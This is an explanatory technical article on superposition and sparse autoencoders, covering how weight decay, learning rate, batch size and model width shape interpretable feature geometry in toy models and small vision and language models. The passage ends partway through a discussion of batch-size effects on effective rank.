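# Training settings, model scale and the survival of interpretable features

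## Features, superposition and the settings fixed before training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its value at a given layer an activation. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model width, m, is the number of entries in the vector, which is several thousand in large models.

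Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), works best when a network stores each concept along its own direction, few concepts are present at once, and the directions don't overlap too much. Small experiments show that this arrangement depends partly on settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and weight decay. Labs choose these settings to get a good model cheaply, and change them as models grow. So an arrangement that SAEs handle well in a small model could be stronger, weaker or different in a model a thousand times larger.

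### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second, any concept that people understand, would exclude regularities that a network may learn but nobody has named. They settled loosely on the third, properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

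The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions in activation space. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

h(x) ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where h(x) is the activation for input x, fᵢ is the strength of feature i in that input, and wᵢ is the fixed direction that belongs to it. The feature itself can be a complicated function of the text; only the last step, from feature strengths to activation, is linear. One argument for the hypothesis is that neural networks consist mostly of linear maps, so a later layer can pick out a linearly stored feature with a single dot product. It is only an approximation, though. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, lists quantities that language models store along curves, and concepts that take up several dimensions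 at once.

These directions need not line up with individual entries of the vector. One could rotate every vector in the residual stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and have the same model. Individual entries do matter inside a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and researchers call those entries neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, but this doesn't prove that the features overlap. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features start on the axes of two neurons and are rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the feature directions are still perpendicular.

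Superposition is a statement about the directions. A space of m dimensions has room for m mutually perpendicular directions and no more, so a network that stores n > m features has to let some of them overlap. The cost is interference. Reading feature i with a dot product along wᵢ (taking the directions to have length 1) returns

fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ, summed over every other feature j

and the sum is the contribution of the others. A network can also drop features rather than squeeze them in. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes this with an effective count r of represented features. Up to r = m the directions can all be perpendicular; between m and n, features share space and some go missing; at r = n the network represents everything.

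### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Take

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. Every pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, deletes the two wrong readouts, and recovery is exact.

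When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU removes the third, leaving the right two features at half their true strength. If feature 2 is less than half as strong as feature 1, its readout is negative and the ReLU removes it too. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

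Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the same idea with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane. If colours that use all three primaries are excluded, each remaining colour has its own point. Sparsity matters because superposition works to the extent that combinations that would share a point don't occur.

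Higher-dimensional spaces can hold many more directions with small overlaps. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any pair is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), the Welch bound. The triangle's overlap of 1/2 equals this bound. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is only about 0.016. Small overlaps can still add up. With fifty other features active at strength 1 and every overlap at 0.016, interference could reach about 0.8 if all the signs agreed, though it would typically be nearer 0.1 with random signs. The theory of Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows the same gap between the typical and the worst case. With well-spread directions, a ReLU readout finds the right set of active features for nearly all random inputs when up to roughly m/log n features are active, but their guarantee for every possible input covers only up to about √m active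 features.

### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

In a real language model nobody has the list of directions. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to guess it from a large collection of activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation and x̂ the reconstruction. The entries of z are the SAE's latents, usually many more of them than m, and each column of W_dec is the direction that goes with one latent. The b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

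‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of all latent values, pushes most latents to zero. The penalty has a side effect: it also shrinks the latents that ought to be active. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK SAE, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

An SAE latent is only a candidate for a feature. The SAE's training loss does not require latents to match concepts that a person would recognise or the pieces that the network itself uses, so researchers score SAEs in several ways.

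The number of active latents per token, L₀, measures sparsity. Reconstruction error is the mean of ‖x − x̂‖², which Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always guessing the average activation, so that 1 means the SAE has learned nothing. Recovered cross-entropy is a test of behaviour. One runs the language model with x̂ in place of x and records its prediction loss, H_SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, then compute

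(H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

where H_orig is the loss of the untouched model and H_zero the loss after setting the activation to zero. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm. Setting an activation to zero does so much damage, however, that even mediocre reconstructions score high.

Dead latents are dictionary entries that never activate. In practice, researchers usually count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in an SAE of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

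A latent is monosemantic if it responds to only one recognisable concept. Researchers automate this judgement. In one method from Karvonen and colleagues, a language model reads texts that activate a latent, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. In another method, sparse probing, researchers start from a known concept such as positive sentiment, pick the latent that tracks it best, and check how well that latent alone can classify texts.

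### What readable geometry could mean

"Interpretability-friendly" geometry could refer to at least four properties, each with its own measurements.

The most basic property is sparse recoverability, which means that a decoder can recover the features' values when few features are active. Prieto and colleagues make it part of the definition of superposition. For each feature, they require R² = 1 − (the decoder's mean squared error)/(the feature's variance) to be close to 1. The score depends heavily on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single dimension, one at +1 and the other at −1, each present independently with probability p. A ReLU decoder fails only when both are present, and reaches R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), about 0.99 for p = 0.01. The best linear decoder reaches only 1/2, however rare the features are. In a real model the true values are unknown, so researchers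 usually measure reconstruction error at a fixed L₀ instead.

Next there is the overlap itself. A common measure is the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself,

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

with the sum running over all features, i included. It equals 1 for a direction perpendicular to all the others and 2/3 for each corner of the triangle. Less overlap makes for simpler reading, but not all overlap is noise. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, separate incidental interference, where unrelated features share space because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where the sharing reflects a real relation, as with the days of the week. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between correlated features can help: "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", usually correctly. So the property worth having is overlap that is low or else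 well organised, and a single average over all pairs can't tell disorder from structure.

Most users of SAEs want monosemantic latents. Monosemanticity depends on both the language model and the SAE, which makes it hard to use as evidence about the model alone. A change in SAE training can change the monosemanticity score while the model stays the same.

Finally, a few dimensions should not dominate the activations. If two perpendicular activations of length 1 each gain an extra coordinate with the value 3, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9, though their content has not changed. Such outliers distort geometric measurements. Directions with very large variance can also take up an SAE's capacity, because reconstructing the largest values accurately reduces squared error the most. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 latents around one high-variance direction.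 Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output, and an SAE trained to preserve both the output and later activations used two latents for it.

A related number, effective rank, describes a whole matrix. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, apply it to the unembedding matrix. Take the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the matrix, which give its strength along each of its principal directions, turn them into shares pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ, and compute

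effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give about 1.4. Dividing by the largest possible rank makes the maximum 1. A low value means that a few directions carry most of the matrix's strength. Features can still overlap when the value is high. The triangle's matrix has two equal singular values, so its effective rank is 2, the maximum, even though every pair of its features overlaps.

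Any of these properties can easily change without the others. Two features at opposite ends of one line overlap as much as two directions can, yet a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly when they are rare. Months arranged in a circle are well organised, but an SAE that looks for separate directions may split the circle into pieces. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could reconstruct every activation with one active latent, and we would learn nothing from it. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix changed with the training settings while the final-layer activations hardly changed. A training setting could therefore improve one property and damage another, so a result about "the geometry" means little unless we know which property the experiment measured.

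### One step of training

Training repeats a small correction to the weights, very many times. The rule for the correction is the optimizer, and the long-standing default for language models is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. For a single weight w, one step in today's usual form is

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η ĝ / (√v̂ + ε)

where ĝ is a running average of recent gradients (the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest), v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ evens out the step sizes, so that each weight moves by something like η whether its gradients are large or small.

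The learning rate η sets how far each step moves the weights. Weight decay λ shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ at each step, so a weight stays large only if gradient updates keep offsetting the shrinkage. The batch size B is the number of tokens used to compute the average gradient for each step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and, for the same amount of data, fewer steps. The parametrization is the set of rules that ties initial weights and learning rates to model size. One such set, µP (maximal update parametrization), makes the learning rate of the large internal matrices proportional to 1/m.

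Earlier implementations of weight decay added a penalty on large weights to the loss. The penalty's gradient was then divided by √v̂, so it hardly affected the weights with the largest gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter took the decay out of this division, so that all weights shrink at the same rate. Their version does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, but PyTorch, the most common software library, does, as Wang and Aitchison (2024) note in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*. The same reported λ can therefore produce quite different amounts of decay in the two versions.

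η and λ also act jointly. Wang and Aitchison show that the repeated shrinking makes each weight a moving average of past updates, with a memory of about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1 that is some 33,000 steps, a third of a run of 100,000. For a run on D tokens this share is B/(ηλD), the AdamW timescale. The ratio of the two settings matters as well. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, use the fact that in networks with normalisation the typical size of a weight settles near a multiple of √(η/λ), whatever its starting value. Roughly, then, the product ηλ controls how long the weights remember and the ratio η/λ how large they get.

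The geometry of features may depend on these settings, because weight decay penalizes long weight vectors and every feature a network stores needs a vector of nonzero length. One can test this by training the same small network repeatedly, changing one setting at a time, and measuring recoverability, overlap and the other properties of the features.

Scale could change the training settings or their effects. µP lowers the learning rate as models get wider, and Wang and Aitchison find that the best weight decay then rises with width and falls with the amount of data. Even if the settings stay the same, they might act differently in a larger model, because a network with more dimensions has less need to crowd its features. Experiments on toy models, where the experimenter has planted every feature, can answer much of the question of whether the settings change with scale. Finding out whether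 their effects change requires evidence from large models, whose features nobody knows in advance and which hardly anyone can afford to train twice.

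## How weight decay changes the way features are packed

Weight decay pushes a network toward short feature vectors, and how the network responds depends on the data. When features occur independently, strong decay makes the network drop the rarer ones, as Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) demonstrated in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, and give the rest nearly perpendicular directions. Prieto and colleagues showed that decay can also make a network store related features along shared directions if those features tend to occur together.

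### One toy model, many decay settings

Liu, Liu and Gore started from the toy model that Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it. The input is a list of n feature strengths. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and if present it takes a random strength between 0 and 2. The features are numbered from most to least frequent, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i^α. At α = 0 all features are equally common, and word frequencies in ordinary text have an α close to 1. The probabilities sum to 1, so an input contains one active feature on average.

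The network has one vector wᵢ of m numbers for each feature, and one bias bᵢ. It adds up the vectors of the active features, h = Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ, and then uses the same vectors to read the features back:

yᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xⱼ + bᵢ), summed over every other feature j

Training minimises ‖y − x‖². The first term in the bracket is the signal, which is recovered at full strength if wᵢ has length 1. The sum is the interference. A slightly negative bias removes small amounts of interference but also lowers the signal. If wᵢ has length zero, the network has not stored feature i.

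In the main set of runs n was 1,000, the width went from 10 to 100, α from 0 to 2, and weight decay from −1 to 1. Negative decay needs its own rule, since plain negative decay would make weights grow without limit:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηλ wᵢ, if λ ≥ 0

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η|λ| wᵢ (1/‖wᵢ‖ − 1), if λ < 0

The top line is AdamW's ordinary weight decay. The bottom line moves the length of wᵢ towards 1. With η|λ| = 0.01, a vector of length 0.5 grows to 0.505 in one step and a vector of length 2 shrinks to 1.99. Negative decay therefore pushes the network to keep every feature, whether or not that lowers the loss.

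After training, Liu and colleagues counted the fraction of features whose vectors were longer than 1/2. The exact threshold hardly matters, because with positive decay nearly all lengths were close to 0 or 1. With small or negative decay the fraction was about 1, so the network had stored every feature, which they call strong superposition. With large decay, in what they call weak superposition, the fraction fell to about m/n, the share of features that can each have their own dimension. The pattern held for every frequency distribution they tried. The network mostly kept the frequent features and came closest to the ideal of m perpendicular features at a decay of about 0.5. At a decay near 1 it sometimes stored fewer than m, so the strongest decay also removed features that could have had their own dimension.

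### Why the rare features go first

*Emergent phases of superposition* uses a small construction to show that, without weight decay, a network that uses its m dimensions for m features and ignores the rest can always reduce its error by storing another. The construction points the vector of one ignored feature exactly opposite to that of a stored one, where each feature is active with probability p. Storing the extra feature lowers the expected squared error by (4/3)p − p². The two features interfere only when both are active, which has probability p², and this interference raises the expected error by (4/3)p². For p = 0.001, the reduction is about a thousand times the increase.

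Decay adds a cost that doesn't shrink with p. A simplified calculation shows what this does. Suppose feature i overlaps with nothing and has no bias, and write s for its squared length ‖wᵢ‖². Its expected error is (4/3)p(1 − s)². Under plain gradient descent, weight decay amounts to adding a penalty c·s, where c is proportional to the decay. The sum of the two is smallest at

s = 1 − 3c/(8p), if p > 3c/8

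and at s = 0 otherwise. So there is a cut-off frequency. A feature ten times more frequent than the cut-off keeps a squared length of 0.9, and a feature just below it disappears. Interference makes a stored feature less useful, so a feature that has to share its dimensions needs a higher frequency to survive. AdamW rescales the gradients, which means this formula doesn't give the cut-off in the actual experiments, but it does explain why decay removes rare, overlapping features before frequent ones.

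A narrow network drops features even without much decay. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, the same toy model with equally frequent features stores only some of them until the width reaches roughly

m* ≈ E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features, and stores all of them above that. The formula leaves out a constant factor, and uneven frequencies raise the critical width. For the main runs of Liu and colleagues (n = 1,000, E = 1) it gives about 7, less than their narrowest width of 10. Decay was therefore probably responsible for most of the dropping they saw.

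An older experiment shows the effect of width instead. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained this kind of model with 10,000 features, a width of only 2 and an ordinary positive decay of 0.01. About ten features were active per input, so the critical width would be near 70. Given enough training data, the network arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Five features in two dimensions is still superposition, so positive decay doesn't necessarily remove it. A network can also ignore most of its features without the decay being too strong.

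### How the loss depends on width

The two regimes make different predictions about what a wider network gains. Under weak superposition the error comes from features that the network never stored. The best it can do for such a feature is to guess its average strength, which leaves an error equal to the feature's variance, (4/3)pᵢ − pᵢ². For rare features the second term is negligible. If the network stores the m most frequent features, the loss is

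L ≈ (4/3) Σ pᵢ, summed over i > m

When pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and n much larger than m, the summed frequencies of the missing features are proportional to 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. In the trained networks with positive weight decay, the measured losses closely matched this sum.

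Under strong superposition no feature is missing, and the error comes from interference. Suppose only feature j is active, with strength 1. Every other output should be zero, but output i receives the overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, so its squared error is of the order of the squared overlap. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so if all directions are equally likely, each of the m squared coordinates averages 1/m. The squared overlap of two random unit vectors is therefore 1/m on average, and doubling the width m should halve the loss.

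Liu and colleagues tested this over a wider range by training networks with 10,240 features and widths m from 8 to 1,024. They fitted the loss as a constant times 1/m^a and found a = 1.01 ± 0.05 when the feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly.

In the trained models, frequent features had vectors slightly longer than 1, which overlapped more evenly than random vectors would. Rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps, some of them close to 1. When frequencies were very uneven, the loss fell faster than 1/m, with an exponent near 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues offer a rough explanation: about m²/2 features can have small, nearly equal overlaps, so the remaining loss comes from the rarer features beyond that number. Summing the frequencies of those rarer features gives a total proportional to 1/m^(2(α−1)).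 Liu and colleagues did not solve for the optimal weights, so both the 1/m rule and this exception rest on geometric arguments and fits to trained networks.

### The smallest possible overlap at realistic widths

However cleverly a network arranges its vectors, it can't push the largest overlap below the Welch bound. The proof is short, and Shi and colleagues give it in terms of the n × n table of all dot products ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. With vectors of length 1, the diagonal entries add up to n, and so do the table's eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the vectors live in m dimensions. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared entries, is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, and is then n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n(n − m)/m for the overlaps. There are n(n − 1) of them, so

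average squared overlap ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1))

and the square root of the right-hand side is the Welch bound.

For 50,000 vectors, roughly one for each token in a GPT-2-sized vocabulary, the bound is √(49,232/(768 × 49,999)), or about 0.036, at a width of 768. At a width of 7,168 it is √(42,832/(7,168 × 49,999)), or about 0.011. Random vectors do almost as well on average, with root-mean-square overlaps of 0.036 and 0.012. But among the 1.25 billion pairs of random vectors at width 768, the largest overlap is expected to be somewhere near 0.2.

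For a fixed number of vectors, making a model about nine times wider thus cuts the unavoidable average squared overlap by a factor of nearly eleven. If wider models also store more features, the bound rises again, though only slightly once n is much larger than m, and it never exceeds 1/√m.

### Measurements on language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They used tokens as a stand-in for the unknown features, treating each token's row in the unembedding matrix as its feature vector.

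Every row had a length clearly above zero, although the vocabularies are many times larger than the widths, so the paper places the models in the strong regime. After the rows were scaled to length 1, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but the points were too noisy for a line fit.

They also measured each model's prediction loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^a + (a constant for each model family and collection)

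using the same C and a throughout. The result was a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. This exponent describes the loss, not the overlaps. Going from a width of 768 to 7,168, it implies that the width-related part of the loss shrinks by a factor of about 7.6, where an exact 1/m law would give 9.3.

The overlap measurement doesn't show that training arranged the rows to limit interference, because a matrix of random numbers would also have no zero rows and a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The result does rule out weak superposition of tokens, in which most rows would have shrunk to almost nothing. Shi and colleagues similarly accept that the measurements support one reading of the unembedding matrix, but point out that the measurements don't explain why the loss of the whole network falls with width. Researchers also usually use SAEs to find concepts in the middle layers,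 and these concepts needn't be packed the way tokens are at the output.

The exponent from the loss fit mixes the effects of width and depth, because larger models in these families are both wider and deeper. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two by writing the loss as a constant plus terms for training time, width and depth. They assumed that the width term is proportional to 1/m and the depth term to one over the number of layers, and fitted only the coefficients. The Pythia models agreed with this formula, though Liu and Gore consider the range of model sizes too small to be conclusive about width. Data from the Chinchilla models, which cover more widths and depths, fitted better. Under their formula, when a given amount of compute is used optimally, limited width accounts for twice as much of the remaining loss as limited depth. The loss data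 are therefore at least compatible with interference that falls as 1/m. A direct test would change the interference at a fixed width and measure whether the loss changes.

### Why positive decay leaves them superposed

Engineers normally train language models with positive weight decay, which pushes the toy model toward weak superposition. Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why language models end up strongly superposed anyway, but they did not study the question.

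One is the loss function. Language models use cross-entropy, which compares the score of the correct token with the scores of all the others. In a simplified example from Liu and colleagues, the final vector has length 1 and points exactly along the row of the correct token i. If the other scores are near zero, the loss is

ln(1 + (n − 1)e^(−‖wᵢ‖))

For 50,000 tokens, this is 10.8 when the row has length 0 and about 0.015 when it has length 15. A token whose row has shrunk to zero gets the same score in every context, so the model could not learn which contexts it belongs in. Training therefore strongly favors long rows, and moderate weight decay may not outweigh that pressure. This explanation applies to tokens at the output, and less obviously to abstract features inside the network.

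The other reason is sparsity. A passage of text uses very few of the words and concepts a model knows, so features in superposition rarely interfere with each other. If 50 out of a million features were active at a time, the critical width from *Emergent phases of superposition* would be around 500, far below the several thousand dimensions of a large model. Nobody knows the real numbers for language, but they would have to be very different for width to force a large model to drop features.

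It is also hard to say what counts as large decay. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 to put their bigger toy networks in the weak regime, and λ = 0.1 is also common for language models. But the toy networks had peak learning rates of about 0.006 to 0.02, so their weights averaged over the last 500 to 1,700 updates, compared with about 33,000 for a language model with η = 0.0003. Their losses and gradients differ as well. The toy experiments show the direction of decay's effect, but their λ values shouldn't be applied to language models.

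### When interference helps

The features in all of these toy models are independent, but real features often occur together, like "December" and "Christmas". To study this with known features, Prieto and colleagues built Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for every word that appears in them and a 0 for the rest. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on about 1.6 million of these inputs.

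If two words always appear together, a network with a single dimension can represent each word with the vector 1/√2. Each word's readout is then exactly 1, with 1/2 from its own signal and 1/2 from the other word's interference. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

The same thing works for many words at once. Without the ReLU, the best autoencoder projects each input onto the m directions along which the data vary most. If the data vary only in those directions, reconstruction is exact once the biases account for the averages. The interference on feature i is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is exactly the amount missing from the feature's own signal. Word counts in real text nearly meet this condition, because a few broad topics account for much of the variation.

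A trained network can combine this with filtering. At strength 1, words related to the Beatles push up the readout of "Beatles", and a negative bias with a ReLU keeps the readout at zero when the related words appear without "Beatles". As a result, the network nearly misses "Beatles" in an unrelated text. Prieto and colleagues found that the readout was close to zero when "Beatles" was the only active word, but over real passages the network explained more than half of the word's variance. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

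The geometry was clearest for the months. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and the twelve months' trained vectors formed a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though no month's vector was perpendicular to all the others.

### Why decay brings the clusters back

Weight decay favours constructive interference because the vectors can be shorter. If a network stores n features separately and uses a ReLU to filter out the interference, each feature needs a vector of length about 1 to be recovered at full strength, so the squared lengths add up to about n. A projection onto m directions has a much smaller total, m, because its matrix of dot products has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the diagonal entries ‖wᵢ‖² have the same sum as the eigenvalues.

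For 10,000 words and a width of 800, the total squared length is 10,000 with filtering and 800 with sharing. Filtering can still be worthwhile because it recovers details that no small set of shared directions captures. But weight decay shrinks long vectors by more than short ones at every step, which favours sharing.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. At a width of 200, the network had so little room that it used shared directions even without decay, and related words such as sports terms or proper names formed clusters. At 800, the clusters had largely faded without decay but came back with it. Across a longer series of widths, they persisted over more of the range with λ = 4 than without decay. Decay thus had an effect similar to narrowing the network.

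Prieto and colleagues judged the clusters on two-dimensional maps of the word vectors, so they give no measure of how much structure a given amount of decay adds, and they show only a few decay values. The clusters also appeared with two other mapping methods, with a different text collection, and in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words seen so far. That transformer is much closer to a language model than the autoencoder is, though its task is unlike predicting the next word.

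Different groups of words also lost their structure at different widths. As the network got wider, the directions for the months became perpendicular while the rarer Roman numerals were still arranged in order. So a single model can contain shared directions for some concepts and separate ones for others. In one network of width 800, a linear decoder reached an R² of at least 0.5 on the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold. More than half of the vocabulary apparently fell below it with either decoder.

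### Fewer features, or features sorted by meaning

Weight decay favours shorter feature vectors in both sets of experiments, but the network's options for shortening them differ. When features are independent, the network can't reduce the total length much without dropping some of them, whereas when features are correlated, it can shorten the vectors of related words and use each to help reconstruct the others. Real text contains both kinds of features, so weight decay in a language model could plausibly remove some features and organise others.

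Prieto and colleagues found that words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered with related words. The network placed a rare medical term near other medical terms without storing enough to tell whether that term was present. A researcher who saw only these clusters might conclude that the model represents the term well.

For the same reason, the measure Liu and colleagues use doesn't carry over to correlated data. In a pure projection from 10,000 words to 800 dimensions, the squared lengths add up to 800. A vector longer than 1/2 has a squared length above 1/4, so fewer than 3,200 words can pass the threshold. Their measure would count at least 68% of the words as not stored, including words the network reconstructs accurately from context.

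When a network drops features, an SAE can find the remaining ones more easily because they are nearly perpendicular and interfere little, and it can use a smaller dictionary. But no SAE can recover a dropped feature, and the model may need some of its rare features most when something unusual happens. Liu and colleagues suggest the opposite approach, encouraging superposition to make models more efficient, but they acknowledge that this could make models harder to interpret.

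Overlap organised by meaning could help a person understand a group of latents, because neighbouring directions have related meanings. It could also make the latents less specific. If two words always occur together and share one direction, a single latent for both is correct, since nothing in the activation distinguishes them. If they only occur together often, an SAE may still merge them, because one active latent is sparser than two. That is an error if one wanted the individual words rather than their topic. Shi and colleagues note that such merging may count as a failure under a method designed to find separate directions.

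An SAE can find every feature direction without capturing how those directions are arranged. Ivanov and colleagues describe a space with three features for rock, paper and scissors in one plane and two for heads and tails along a perpendicular line. A standard sparse decomposition returns five directions but doesn't record that three belong to one game and two to another, though this grouping is part of how the network represents them.

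Neither Liu and colleagues nor Prieto and colleagues trained SAEs on their toy networks, so these consequences are inferences from the geometry. They matter for interpreting SAE scores because reconstruction error can fall when the network has dropped features, moved them onto shared directions, or separated them better. Distinguishing these cases requires a list of the true features, which Bag-of-Words Superposition has. Prieto and colleagues propose using it to test SAEs.

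## Experiments that vary the training settings and measure the features

Outside toy networks, only a few teams have changed one training setting at a time and measured the effect on features. They had to measure the features indirectly, for instance with SAEs or effective rank, and their results for weight decay seem at first to conflict.

### SAEs on small vision transformers

The most direct experiment used image classifiers. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, trained 64 ViT-Tiny models on traffic-sign datasets under varied settings and then trained SAEs on them. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer, usually with a width of 192 and 5 to 6 million parameters. It cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

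Weight decay influenced the SAEs more than any other setting. In a matched comparison of weight decay values, the SAEs reused the same small set of latents below a sharp threshold near 0.01 and used a diverse set above it. Across all the models, SAEs with higher monosemanticity and fewer dead latents also recovered the classifier's cross-entropy better in the deep layers.

These findings come from the paper's abstract, which doesn't give the learning rate, the type of SAE or any scores. Without the learning rate, the figure of 0.01 is hard to apply elsewhere. How fast the weights shrink depends on the product ηλ, so a different learning rate would probably move the threshold.

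Part of the effect could come from the SAE's own training, depending on the type of SAE. Weak weight decay lets weights grow, and activations may grow with them. In an SAE with the penalty α‖z‖₁, activations ten times larger make the squared error 100 times larger but the penalty only ten times larger, which is equivalent to dividing α by 10. Unless the researchers first scale all activations to the same size, the same α gives a relatively weaker penalty in models with larger activations.

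*ViSAEBench*, by Gohil, Sheng and Feng, provides further evidence that the model affects SAE scores more than the SAE's settings do. They trained 60 SAEs on five models of the larger ViT-B size, pretrained in four different ways. The choice of model explained over 60% of the variance on five of their seven measures, and over 90% on three. SAE settings mattered more only for reconstruction error. The comparison doesn't isolate weight decay or any other single training setting. Monosemanticity did not predict how well the latents supported fine-grained classification, which is a reason not to rely on one score.

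### 108 small language models

Kulkarni and colleagues ran the broadest sweep on language models, training 18 variants at each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings. The models follow the design of OLMo, an open language model. All have six layers, so the sizes differ mainly in width, from 64 to 768. Most runs used 8 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, and a batch of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. The team's main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, and they did not train SAEs.

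| Setting | Values | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size | 32 to 512 sequences | Rises with batch size, mostly in small models | Lowest at a middle value |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | Rises with decay | The 4M and 8M models do best with weak decay, larger ones with somewhat more |
| Peak learning rate | 0.1, 1 and 10 times a recommended value | Changes little: a slight fall in small models, a slight rise in large ones | Lowest at the recommended value |
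| Final learning rate | 0, 1% or 10% of the peak | Highest at 10% | Rises with the final rate |
| Training data | 8 to 128 billion tokens | Rises with data | Falls with data |

The multiples of the learning rate are those in the paper's table of settings; its text lists slightly different ones.

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the batch-size effect to word frequency. In a small batch, common tokens dominate the gradient and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions, while rare tokens contribute little and inconsistently. A larger batch averages over more tokens, which reduces this imbalance.

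But batch size also changes the number of updates. With 8 billion tokens, a batch of 32 gives about 122,000 steps and a batch of 512 only about 7,600. A random matrix of this shape has an effective rank above 99%, so a model with few updates might score high simply because its matrix has changed less. The runs with more data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The models trained on 128 billion tokens with a batch of 512 also took about 122,000 steps, yet they had a higher effective rank than the 8-billion-token models with a batch of 32. But the longer runs also used sixteen times as much text, so they don't separate the effect of batch size from that of data.

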